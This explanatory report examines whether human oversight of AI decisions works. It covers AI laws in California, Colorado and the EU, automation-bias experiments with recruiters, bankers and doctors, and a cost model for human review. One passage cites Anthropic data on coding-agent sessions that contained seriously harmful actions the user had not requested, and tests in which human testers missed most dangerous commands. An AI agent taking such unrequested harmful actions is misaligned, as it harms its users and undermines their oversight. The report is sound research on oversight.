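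SB 947 would require more than the ability to override. The bill's text, as posted on the legislation tracker GovBuddy (*SB 947*, 2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee must also receive written notice that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, along with a contact for questions.

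A supervisor who clicks "confirm" without checking anything plainly fails this test, and the notice would then contain a false statement. Whether the law requires a good check is much less clear. The supervisor may use personnel files, work samples or witness interviews, but she may also use the data that produced the output, so she can, as SmarterArticles puts it, "check a machine's homework using the machine's own numbers". Suppose the tracker flags a worker for 90 idle minutes because her scanner was broken. A supervisor who opens the log will see 90 idle minutes and can corroborate the flag in well under a minute. If she asks the worker, she will learn about the scanner.

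According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation" and compile supporting information. Legislators removed the investigation from the enacted text. The same weakness caused the manual version of Robodebt to fail in 2015, when staff who received no reply relied on the tax data that had triggered the review.

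The law is stronger on proof. Once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system in the decision, the employer must prove that it either did not rely primarily on the system or complied with the law. This helps dismissed workers considerably, because they rarely know what a supervisor looked at. But only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper check takes an hour of a manager's time at $60, and an employer that skips it has a one-in-twenty chance of paying the penalty, skipping the check costs $25 on average. Officials can also seek punitive damages and legal fees in court, which makes skipping checks less attractive for an employer that does it often.

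### Colorado's presumption

Most of these laws let an employer or bank begin by asserting that a person made the decision, but Colorado's rules start from the assumption that the AI influenced it.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced a 2024 law that never took effect, applies when an AI output "materially influences" an important decision about someone. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. An employer could easily deny this by pointing to the recruiter who made the final choice, so the state's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that make the denial harder. The rules, quoted in Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), presume material influence if a tool scores, ranks or classifies a candidate and the employer reviews the result before or during the decision.

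The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided, including whether she independently reviewed substantial information other than the score, had the time reasonably necessary to do so, and had the authority and expertise to reach her own view. In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies because she saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. The employer cannot rebut it if she simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

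Evidence that the employer sometimes decided against the tool also counts. It is a reasonable clue, since a recruiter who has agreed with 500 scores in a row may not be reading the applications. But it is imperfect, because a careful recruiter will seldom disagree with an accurate tool, and an employer could arrange a few harmless disagreements for the record.

The employer of the recruiter who clicks after ten seconds therefore cannot rebut the presumption. The rejection is still lawful, but the law's other duties apply. The employer must have told candidates that it uses such a tool, and it must explain the tool's role within 30 days of the rejection. A rejected candidate can ask how to correct wrong data and can request a "meaningful human review", which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

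A ten-second check is not enough at that second stage. The statute requires a trained reviewer with authority to change the decision, who considers the available primary evidence, understands the main factors behind the output and "does not default to the system output". Under the rules, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45 days, without using AI. Colorado therefore lets a company make quick automated decisions if it offers a real review to people who object. This saves a lot of work but protects only those who ask, and most recipients in the Robodebt pilots never made contact.

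Employers have complained that the rules leave them too little time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office had offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that this statement does not bind future enforcement.

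Strict enforcement looks unlikely in the near term. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the act, and until 2030 most violators first get 60 days to correct a violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. A court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. As of early December, the rules had been adopted but were not yet final.

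### Why Article 14 does not reach general-purpose models

Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model is not a high-risk system merely because it is powerful or popular. A separate chapter of the Act sets different duties for developers of such models. If a software company builds a loan-scoring tool on top of a general-purpose model, the tool must meet Article 14, but the underlying model need not.

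An employer can also create a high-risk system by accident, for example when a recruiter pastes 200 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking. The Act treats a company that changes a system's purpose in this way as the system's provider, so the employer may take on the developer's duties, including the duty to make human oversight of the system possible. Few employers could do that for a chatbot they did not build. Colorado's law excludes general chatbots from its definition of automated decision-making technology if nobody markets, configures or intends them for important decisions and their terms of use forbid this. A recruiter who intends to use one to rank candidates would probably lose that exclusion.

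Article 14 does not require anyone to be able to understand, override or stop the answers that a single assistant gives hundreds of millions of private users about their health, their money or an election.

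## Do human reviewers catch AI errors?

Most of these laws rely on a reviewer noticing when the AI is wrong. In experiments, reviewers catch some errors and miss many others. How many they catch depends largely on whether they can work out the answer without the AI and on how many outputs they have to check.

Human reviewers also override correct outputs, so the share of errors they catch is not enough to show whether review improves decisions. Suppose loan software judges 900 of 1,000 applicants correctly. If a loan officer corrects half of the 100 mistakes but overturns 60 correct judgments, the bank ends up with 890 correct decisions, ten fewer than with the software alone.

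### The evidence up to 2024

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) is the best-known critique of human review. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasized the official's discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, so the critique covers reviewers but not auditors or directors.

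Green first argues that little evidence supports any of the three approaches. An agency can satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a nominal human reviewer. Discretion helps only if people can tell good outputs from bad ones, and in most studies they override the wrong ones. "Meaningful" involvement usually means that the reviewer understands the algorithm and weighs all the relevant information, but explanations often increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and training reduces over-reliance without eliminating it. A further, structural problem is that agencies buy algorithms because they predict better than staff do, then ask the same staff to check the predictions.

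Similarly, the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person to a stronger AI lowered performance. Later experiments extend the test to language models and coding agents. Several count the errors reviewers catch separately from the ones they introduce, which makes it easier to see where review goes wrong.

### Biased advice in hiring and lending

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington and Indiana University tested whether people correct an AI that prefers one race. They had 528 Americans choose candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with equally good CVs. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so the researchers could discard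 rounds in which someone wasn't paying attention.

Without AI advice, participants favoured white and non-white candidates about equally. When simulated AI recommendations for well-paid jobs backed only white or only non-white candidates, participants favoured the recommended group about 90 per cent of the time. When the recommendations had a moderate bias, which the researchers modelled on real language models, participants chose each group at almost exactly the rate the AI recommended it. Some participants shifted their choices towards the recommendations even though they called them poor.

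These participants were volunteers from an online panel who earned a flat $8.65 whatever they chose. The researchers set the time limit to match the pace of real screening. More importantly, the four serious candidates were equally good, so following the AI never meant rejecting someone better. The experiment therefore shows that biased advice can determine who is chosen when candidates are closely matched, but not that a recruiter would pass over an obviously stronger candidate. Each participant also saw only one round with severe bias, which gave them little chance to spot a pattern.

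In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a small loan to repay. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

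The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. One group of 460 decided alone, a second group of 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third group of 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no difference. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI, which discriminated, as the fair one. Those who decided without AI favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI turned it into a preference for men and led to discrimination against Italians.

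But they did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI put one applicant two grades above the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a machine's advice even when it is good.

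The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), warns that human oversight "may even perpetuate" discrimination. The experiment supports a more modest conclusion, that reviewers who follow an AI this loosely probably reduce the effect of its bias compared with letting it decide alone, but reduce the effect of its good advice just as much. Even so, if biased advice changes five choices in every 100, an individual officer probably won't notice, but a bank with 100,000 applications will have changed 5,000 outcomes.

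This experiment applies better to real oversight than the American one because 44 per cent of its participants had more than five years' experience and their choices affected their pay. But the amounts were small, averaging about €6 for hiring staff and €4.40 for bankers, and no participant answered to a manager or regulator. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

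### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical experiments measure this more cleanly because most of their cases have a right answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries 16 exam-style questions each. The doctors first answered each question alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers.

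With the AI's help, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes but abandoned 23 right answers.

How the doctors handled the AI's mistakes matters most for oversight. In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31 (about 65 per cent). The paper's counts imply another 44 cases in which both were wrong at first, and none of those ended with the right answer. So when the AI was wrong, the final answer was right only about a third of the time. The same counts imply that the AI alone was right in 87.5 per cent of cases. Doctors with AI did better than doctors without it but worse than the AI alone, as one would expect from Vaccaro and colleagues' review.

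Doctors were much more likely to keep their own right answer when they judged that no source supported the AI's wrong one. They kept it in 23 of 25 such cases, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support the AI's answer. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The doctors also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which probably made them harder to sway than a loan officer who sees the score first.

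*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had taken 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with suggestions from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. Half of them, chosen at random, received suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

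Doctors given error-free AI suggestions scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3 per cent for those given the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If all of it came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in each. Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether bad advice was worse than no advice. The errors lowered scores even though the doctors had training of a kind few loan officers are likely to get.

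The steepest fall in accuracy comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the very experienced. Experience helped a lot, but it did not stop specialists from misreading images they would normally have read correctly. The researchers had invented the suggestions and deliberately put correct ones first, so the exact figures are weak evidence about any product in use.

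A randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) gave more reassuring results. Pathologists reviewed cases both with and without AI, and their accuracy fell after AI advice in only 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6 per cent. Improvements were more frequent than losses. The percentage is low partly because the AI displayed an incorrect prediction in only 120 observations. In 12 observations, the pathologists' loss of accuracy met the trial's strict definition of adopting the AI's error. They did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they may have got some of those cases wrong without AI as well. Even so, wrong advice misled these pathologists much less often than it misled the radiologists. One plausible reason is that the AI's reputation was deserved and the pathologists could read the tissue for themselves.

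Newer trials have also compared doctors who use AI with AI alone, the comparison relevant to Vaccaro and colleagues' finding. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three of them. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and they did not reliably beat GPT-4 alone. In the third, from 2026, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but doctors with AI again did not reliably beat AI alone. The case for AI as an aid to doctors remains good after these trials, but there is less support for the hope that a doctor's review will make a strong AI system more accurate.

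### Permission prompts for coding agents

People who supervise AI agents often make decisions in seconds, dozens or hundreds of times a day, while a doctor may spend ten minutes on a case. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users for permission before running commands on their computers. Some of these commands can delete files or leak data.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know that approving it would do no damage. They caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. An automated AI check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

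The testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, which suggests that keeping human reviewers as a second check would add little.

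Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing permission prompts with the automated check, so it had an interest in the result. It did not report how many safe commands the check blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The testers worked in a mock environment with none of their own files at risk, which would tend to make them careless. Knowing that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, would tend to counteract this.

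Anthropic's data on real use suggest that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, and because an AI model graded the harm. Real users also approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, but that figure alone proves little, since most commands are safe and a perfectly attentive user would also approve nearly all of them.

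The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code shows them for whole tasks, but only 3 per cent of single permission requests. Some of the rejected plans surely reflect a change of mind rather than a mistake in the plan. But plans are also easier to judge, because each one arrives once, in ordinary language, and the user can compare it with what she wanted. A permission request can be a cryptic command that arrives after dozens of others in the same afternoon.

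Users seem to change how they oversee AI agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use its agents found that new users let the agent run without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a summary on an investment professionals' forum. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of steps compared with 5 per cent for beginners.

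Anthropic counted interruptions, which are not necessarily caught errors, and its figures fit several explanations. The optimistic one, which may well be true, is that people learn to watch for trouble instead of checking everything, moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Other possible explanations are that someone who no longer approves each step can object only by interrupting, and that experienced users set harder tasks, on which an agent goes wrong more often.

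### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the usual name for the pattern in these experiments. Green distinguishes two kinds of mistake it produces. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as the radiologists did. In an error of omission, the reviewer fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, a loan officer who never opens the approved files will miss a borrower who plainly can't repay.

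A classic account by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) treats automation bias as a problem of attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises the account as saying that people rely on automated systems, and adopt their advice without checking, because of how they divide limited attention among tasks. An officer with 40 files waiting looks hardest where she expects problems, and she doesn't expect them from a system that is usually right. This helps explain why experts are vulnerable too, since they don't apply their skill to every case.

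Rare errors make the problem worse. Suppose the loan software is wrong once in 100 files and a proper check takes ten minutes. The officer spends almost 17 hours finding one mistake, and her checks of the other 99 files change nothing. If a better version is wrong once in 1,000 files, she needs 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work. She also gets less practice at recognising mistakes. The testers' falling catch rate fits this explanation, although tiredness would produce the same decline.

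This casts doubt on the catch rates from medical experiments, in which the AI was often wrong by design. It was wrong in 30 per cent of the later mammograms and in half of the cases given to the Pakistani doctors who received flawed suggestions. Errors are usually rarer in practice, so reviewers may be less alert and catch a smaller share of them. But there will also be fewer errors to catch, and people's trust in the system will be more justified.

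Some reviewers are attentive but lack the information to see the error. Even by reading all five CVs closely, the volunteers in the American hiring experiment could not have learned that the AI favoured one race across hundreds of other choices. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify, and that junior staff agree with wrong outputs more often. An explanation from the system is a poor substitute for independent evidence. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of that advice did not prevent this.

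A fourth cause is selective agreement, in which reviewers accept advice that suits what they already wanted and reject the rest. Some of the strongest evidence concerns American judges who receive a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk. In the studies Green reviews, judges frequently override recommendations to release people and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Judges may know things that the score leaves out, but that alone would not obviously explain a consistent difference by race.

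Gaudeul and colleagues likewise conclude that their professionals followed the discriminatory AI more when it matched their own preferences, but their data fit this poorly. The professionals' preferences influenced whom they chose no more strongly with AI advice than without it. People in that experiment seem to have brought their own biases to the task, and the AI neither reduced nor amplified them.

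### Trained staff with something at stake

One objection to the experiments is that people take more care when a mistake would hurt somebody. There is less evidence from real workplaces than from laboratories, and the workplace results are mixed.

*Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart traces that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases and presumably rejected it in the rest, so they did much better than the radiologists in the laboratory. Still, in a tenth of all cases, patients took powerful drugs they did not need.

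Green's examples from government vary even more, though all three involve trained people with real responsibility. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges, by contrast, often disregard the algorithm, usually in favor of detention. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool helps child-welfare staff decide which reports of neglect to investigate, and an evaluation found that staff overrode many of its errors.

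One likely reason for the difference is that reviewers face more blame for one type of mistake than for the other. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, her name may appear in the newspaper, but hardly anybody will learn if she detains a harmless person. This pressure makes reviewers more careful about the first type of mistake and can make them worse at avoiding the second. A bank that penalises loan officers for bad loans but not for wrongful refusals should expect them to override the software mostly by refusing loans it would approve.

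No single catch rate from these studies will therefore transfer to another workplace. The 13.6 per cent for quick permission prompts is a poor guide to an officer who spends half an hour on a file, as is the dermatologists' 65 per cent to one who has 30 seconds. The evidence does rule out assuming that a trained person with the power to override the AI will find most of its errors, so a deployer that wants to rely on its reviewers has to measure how they perform.

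### When an oversight rule protects a faulty system

Green's second claim is that when lawmakers skip that measurement, a rule requiring human oversight can let agencies adopt flawed algorithms. The rule reassures the public that a system is safe, so an agency can introduce an algorithm that it could not have defended without human review. If the reviewers then miss the algorithm's errors, the rule has made matters worse, because without it the agency might have had to fix the algorithm or give it up.

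One of Green's main examples is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, *State v. Loomis*. The court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. It recognised that the tool could be wrong or biased, so it required a written list of concerns to accompany the scores and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

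Green finds this incoherent, because there is no reason to show judges a score that may not alter sentences, and if it may alter them, the court should have asked whether the tool was accurate and fair enough to do so. This argument is slightly too simple, since advice can be useful in some cases without having changed the outcome of this one. But Green is right that the court treated the judge's discretion as an answer to doubts about the tool's quality, and studies of how judges use that discretion do not support the court's confidence in it.

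The rule can also shift blame down to the people using the system, whom Elish calls "moral crumple zones". After Detroit police arrested a man because of an obviously wrong facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief called the investigative work "sloppy". The officers should have checked the match, but they had not chosen to buy a system that, by the chief's account, was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

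Green proposes that government agencies prove their case before they use an algorithm for important decisions. The procedure has two stages.

In the first, the agency publishes a written justification. The agency must show that the use does not cross a "red line", such as facial recognition by police, which Green would ban. It then assesses how much individual judgement the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Where a decision needs little judgement and the algorithm has passed rigorous, open tests, Green would rely mostly on the algorithm. Where a decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should also decide, unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

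If the agency plans to combine human judgment with an algorithm, it must also show that its staff can oversee the algorithm. Green suggests testing this in laboratory experiments, first with ordinary people and then with the staff who will do the job. Green also suggests continued monitoring afterwards, for example to check whether officials override the algorithm more often for one race. Article 14 of the AI Act does not require proof that overseers catch errors.

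In the second stage, the public or an elected body has to approve the justification. Green's model for cities is a Cambridge, Massachusetts ordinance that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. National agencies could publish proposals and answer public comments, as American agencies already do for new regulations.

The proposal has weaknesses. It applies only to government, whereas most hiring and lending decisions are private. Laboratory tests may mislead, because judges and child-welfare staff behave so differently in practice. The proposal also places the whole burden of proof on the algorithm. An agency whose unaided staff make many biased decisions can continue without publishing anything, while an agency with a more accurate tool has to wait for a hearing. Huq, who prefers a well-calibrated machine to a hurried official, could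 fairly ask why officials don't have to pass the same test.

Even so, requiring proof beforehand would address a failure that no reviewer could have corrected file by file. The confidential Robodebt proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention income averaging. Officials might have left it out of a public document too, but welfare groups and lawyers would at least have had a chance to ask how the department planned to calculate the debts.

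## What makes oversight work in practice?

Green proposes requiring agencies to prove that their staff can oversee an algorithm. To do this, an agency would first need to know what makes an overseer effective. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

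### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Causal power is the ability to change the outcome. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers could formally override the result, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above, according to TechDispatch. Advisers under those managers had very little causal power.

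Epistemic access means the overseer can find out what she needs to know about the case, the system and the risk. Gaube and colleagues divide this into having the information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. Suppose loan software overlooks an applicant's overtime pay. The loan officer can catch the error only if the payslip is in the file, she notices it, and she realises it means the score is wrong. Training may help her interpret the payslip, but it won't help if the payslip isn't in the file.

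Self-control is the ability to direct one's own actions, which an overseer loses if she is exhausted or drunk. Having fitting intentions means being willing to make the effort needed to reduce the risk. It can be hard to tell which of the two is missing. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. She was neglecting her job, but people are also bad at staying alert during long periods of passive monitoring. American accident investigators also criticised Uber's system for doing too little to keep her attention on the road.

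Employers influence intentions too. TechDispatch reports that Robodebt's managers set targets that prioritized the number of debt notices over their accuracy. Employees who take the time to check notices carefully can look unproductive under such targets, so even conscientious ones have a reason to check less.

How much power or knowledge an overseer needs depends on the task, but more of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. More training, for example, would not have helped a Polish adviser whose manager prohibited overrides.

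Sterz and colleagues also argue that an overseer with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. An employer that withholds any of these cannot fairly hold her responsible. Elish makes the same complaint about moral crumple zones. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These findings concern perceptions, not skill, but they suggest that people can tell when their oversight is nominal.

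### Time, authority and independence

The employer supplies much of what an overseer needs, starting with time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of three people with backgrounds in computer science or psychology to oversee an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that directed their attention, such as working out where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops did not establish which approach catches the most errors, but overseers with so little time need some way to choose which answers to check.

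A rule that permits overrides is not enough to give a bank officer authority. If she overrides the software and is wrong, the mistake is visibly hers, but if she agrees with a wrong score, she can blame the software. Unless the bank treats the two mistakes alike, agreeing is safest for her career.

Independence has two parts. The first is independence from the AI's answer, which an employer can protect by having the reviewer record her judgement before she sees the AI's score. The same applies to a second reviewer. TechDispatch describes a parallel check in which neither reviewer knows what the other decided.

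The other part is independence from whoever profits from the system. TechDispatch describes legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be mistaken or self-interested. Among other things, Laux would limit how long auditors and review panels serve, so they don't grow too close to the organisation they check. The drawback of frequent rotation is that a new auditor knows less about the system than the one she replaces.

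### Three layers around a brain scan

One person rarely has the time, information and authority to oversee everything about a system. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers, which they illustrate with an AI tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The tool marks suspicious regions, estimates the probability of a bleed and can move urgent scans up the queue.

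In the real-time layer, the radiologist compares the AI's marks with the scan, the patient's history and any earlier scans. She may recognise that a bright spot is a harmless calcification rather than blood, and override the alert. She can also find a bleed the AI missed, although a busy radiologist might look less carefully at scans the AI has placed at the back of the queue.

In the systemic layer, senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers review many cases at once, perhaps weekly or monthly. They watch for changes in the alert rate and for clusters of overrides. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the AI starts to miss small bleeds on that scanner's images. A radiologist who catches one miss sees an isolated mistake, but someone reading the month's records may find 11 misses from the same machine. The hospital can then stop using the AI on that scanner, have it retrained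 or suspend it altogether.

In the compliance layer, compliance officers and regulators check whether the hospital and the manufacturer meet their legal obligations. They work from audits, incident reports and patients' claims, and can demand retraining or withdraw the product's certification. Unlike the hospital's staff, who can protect only their own patients, a regulator can act for every hospital that uses the tool.

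Each layer depends on information from the others. If a radiologist corrects the AI's error without recording it, she protects her patient, but the monthly review will miss the error. Adding overseers can also make each one less careful. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The remedy is to write down who watches for each kind of problem and who has to act on it.

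### When review is worth its cost

Even a well-supported reviewer can do more harm than good if the AI is already accurate. Whether review pays depends on six quantities:

- *p*, the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong
- *d*, the share of those errors that reviewers catch and correct
- *f*, the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly override
- *L*, the cost of an error that nobody corrects
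- *M*, the cost of a wrong override
- *c*, the cost of reviewing one case

On average, reviewing a case prevents *p·d·L* of harm. It also causes (1 − *p*)·*f·M* of new harm and costs *c*. Review therefore pays if

*p·d·L* > (1 − *p*)·*f·M* + *c*.

If software decides 10,000 loan applications and gets 2 per cent wrong, it makes 200 mistakes. Reviewers who catch 60 per cent of these correct 120, but if they also overturn 3 per cent of the 9,800 correct decisions, they introduce 294 new mistakes. Even if review were free, it would break even only if a software error were about two and a half times as harmful as a wrong override. At five minutes a case, the review takes 833 hours.

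The result depends heavily on how good the software is. The table keeps the same reviewers and changes only the error rate.

| AI error rate | Errors caught in 10,000 cases | Correct decisions overturned | Cost of an error, relative to a wrong override, at which free review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 270 | 0.45 |
| 5% | 300 | 285 | 0.95 |
| 2% | 120 | 294 | 2.45 |
| 0.5% | 30 | 299 | about 10 |

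If a bank introduces human review when its software is wrong in one case in ten, and the software then improves, the review could be making the bank's decisions worse a few years later, even if the reviewers work just as well as before. Their performance would probably decline too, since people become less alert when errors are rare.

High stakes can still justify reviewing a very accurate system. A missed brain bleed may kill the patient, while an unnecessary second look at a healthy scan takes a few minutes. But a radiologist can also dismiss a correct alert, which is as harmful as missing the bleed. A hospital should calculate the benefits and harms of review separately for scans the AI flags and scans it clears, because a single average could hide the difference.

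The result also depends on whose losses are counted. A bank that bears only a tenth of an applicant's loss from a wrongful refusal will include only that tenth in *L*, and may drop a review that is worth doing once the whole loss is counted. The formula can therefore support a legal duty to review even when the bank's own accounts do not justify one.

Human review may improve decisions more when it covers only the cases where the software is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the software can identify its 1,000 least certain decisions, and these contain 120 of the 200 errors. The same reviewers would catch 72 errors and overturn only 26 correct decisions, in 83 hours instead of 833. Although they would correct fewer errors than under full review, the bank would make 46 more correct decisions than with the software alone, instead of 174 fewer.

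This works only if the software's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Nobody would see the other 80 errors, which the software made with confidence, and they might fall mostly on one group of applicants. The bank would still need to check a random sample of the decisions that staff don't review. But TechDispatch points out that sampling doesn't protect people outside the sample until somebody uses the findings to fix the system.

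The formula also leaves out some benefits of review. An override that exposes a general flaw can prevent thousands of later errors if the flaw is reported to the systemic layer. An applicant may also value being heard by a person, even when this does not make the decision more accurate.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

A bank can't use the formula unless it knows *d* and *f*, and its ordinary records contain neither. Those records show how often reviewers disagree with the software, but not who was right. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases, according to TechDispatch. The officers may have trusted it blindly, or it may usually have been right.

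The loan example shows that an agreement rate reveals little about how well reviewers catch errors. The reviewers override 414 of 10,000 decisions, so they agree with the software about 96 per cent of the time. Reviewers who overrode 414 decisions at random would have the same agreement rate, but would catch only about eight errors instead of 120.

Testers can check whether reviewers catch errors by giving them some outputs known to be wrong. In a non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisory agency suggests that developers build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs (AESIA, 2025). For example, an insulin system might propose an unsuitable dose, and the doctor would have to notice the error, reject the dose and enter the right one. The deployer would use the mode before launch and in training.

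AESIA would confine forced errors to test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. But baggage screening shows that live testing is sometimes possible. TechDispatch describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she found them. A bank could do something similar with invented applicants, as long as it removed their files before anyone acted on them. Live testing measures whether officers find errors on an ordinary afternoon with 40 files waiting, rather than in a pre-launch test they are expecting. It also gives them a reason to keep looking.

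Measuring *f* also requires correct outputs, because without them a reviewer who rejected every output would get a perfect score. The bank could mix in old applications whose outcome it knows, or have independent experts agree on the right answer beforehand, and then count how often reviewers overturn correct outputs.

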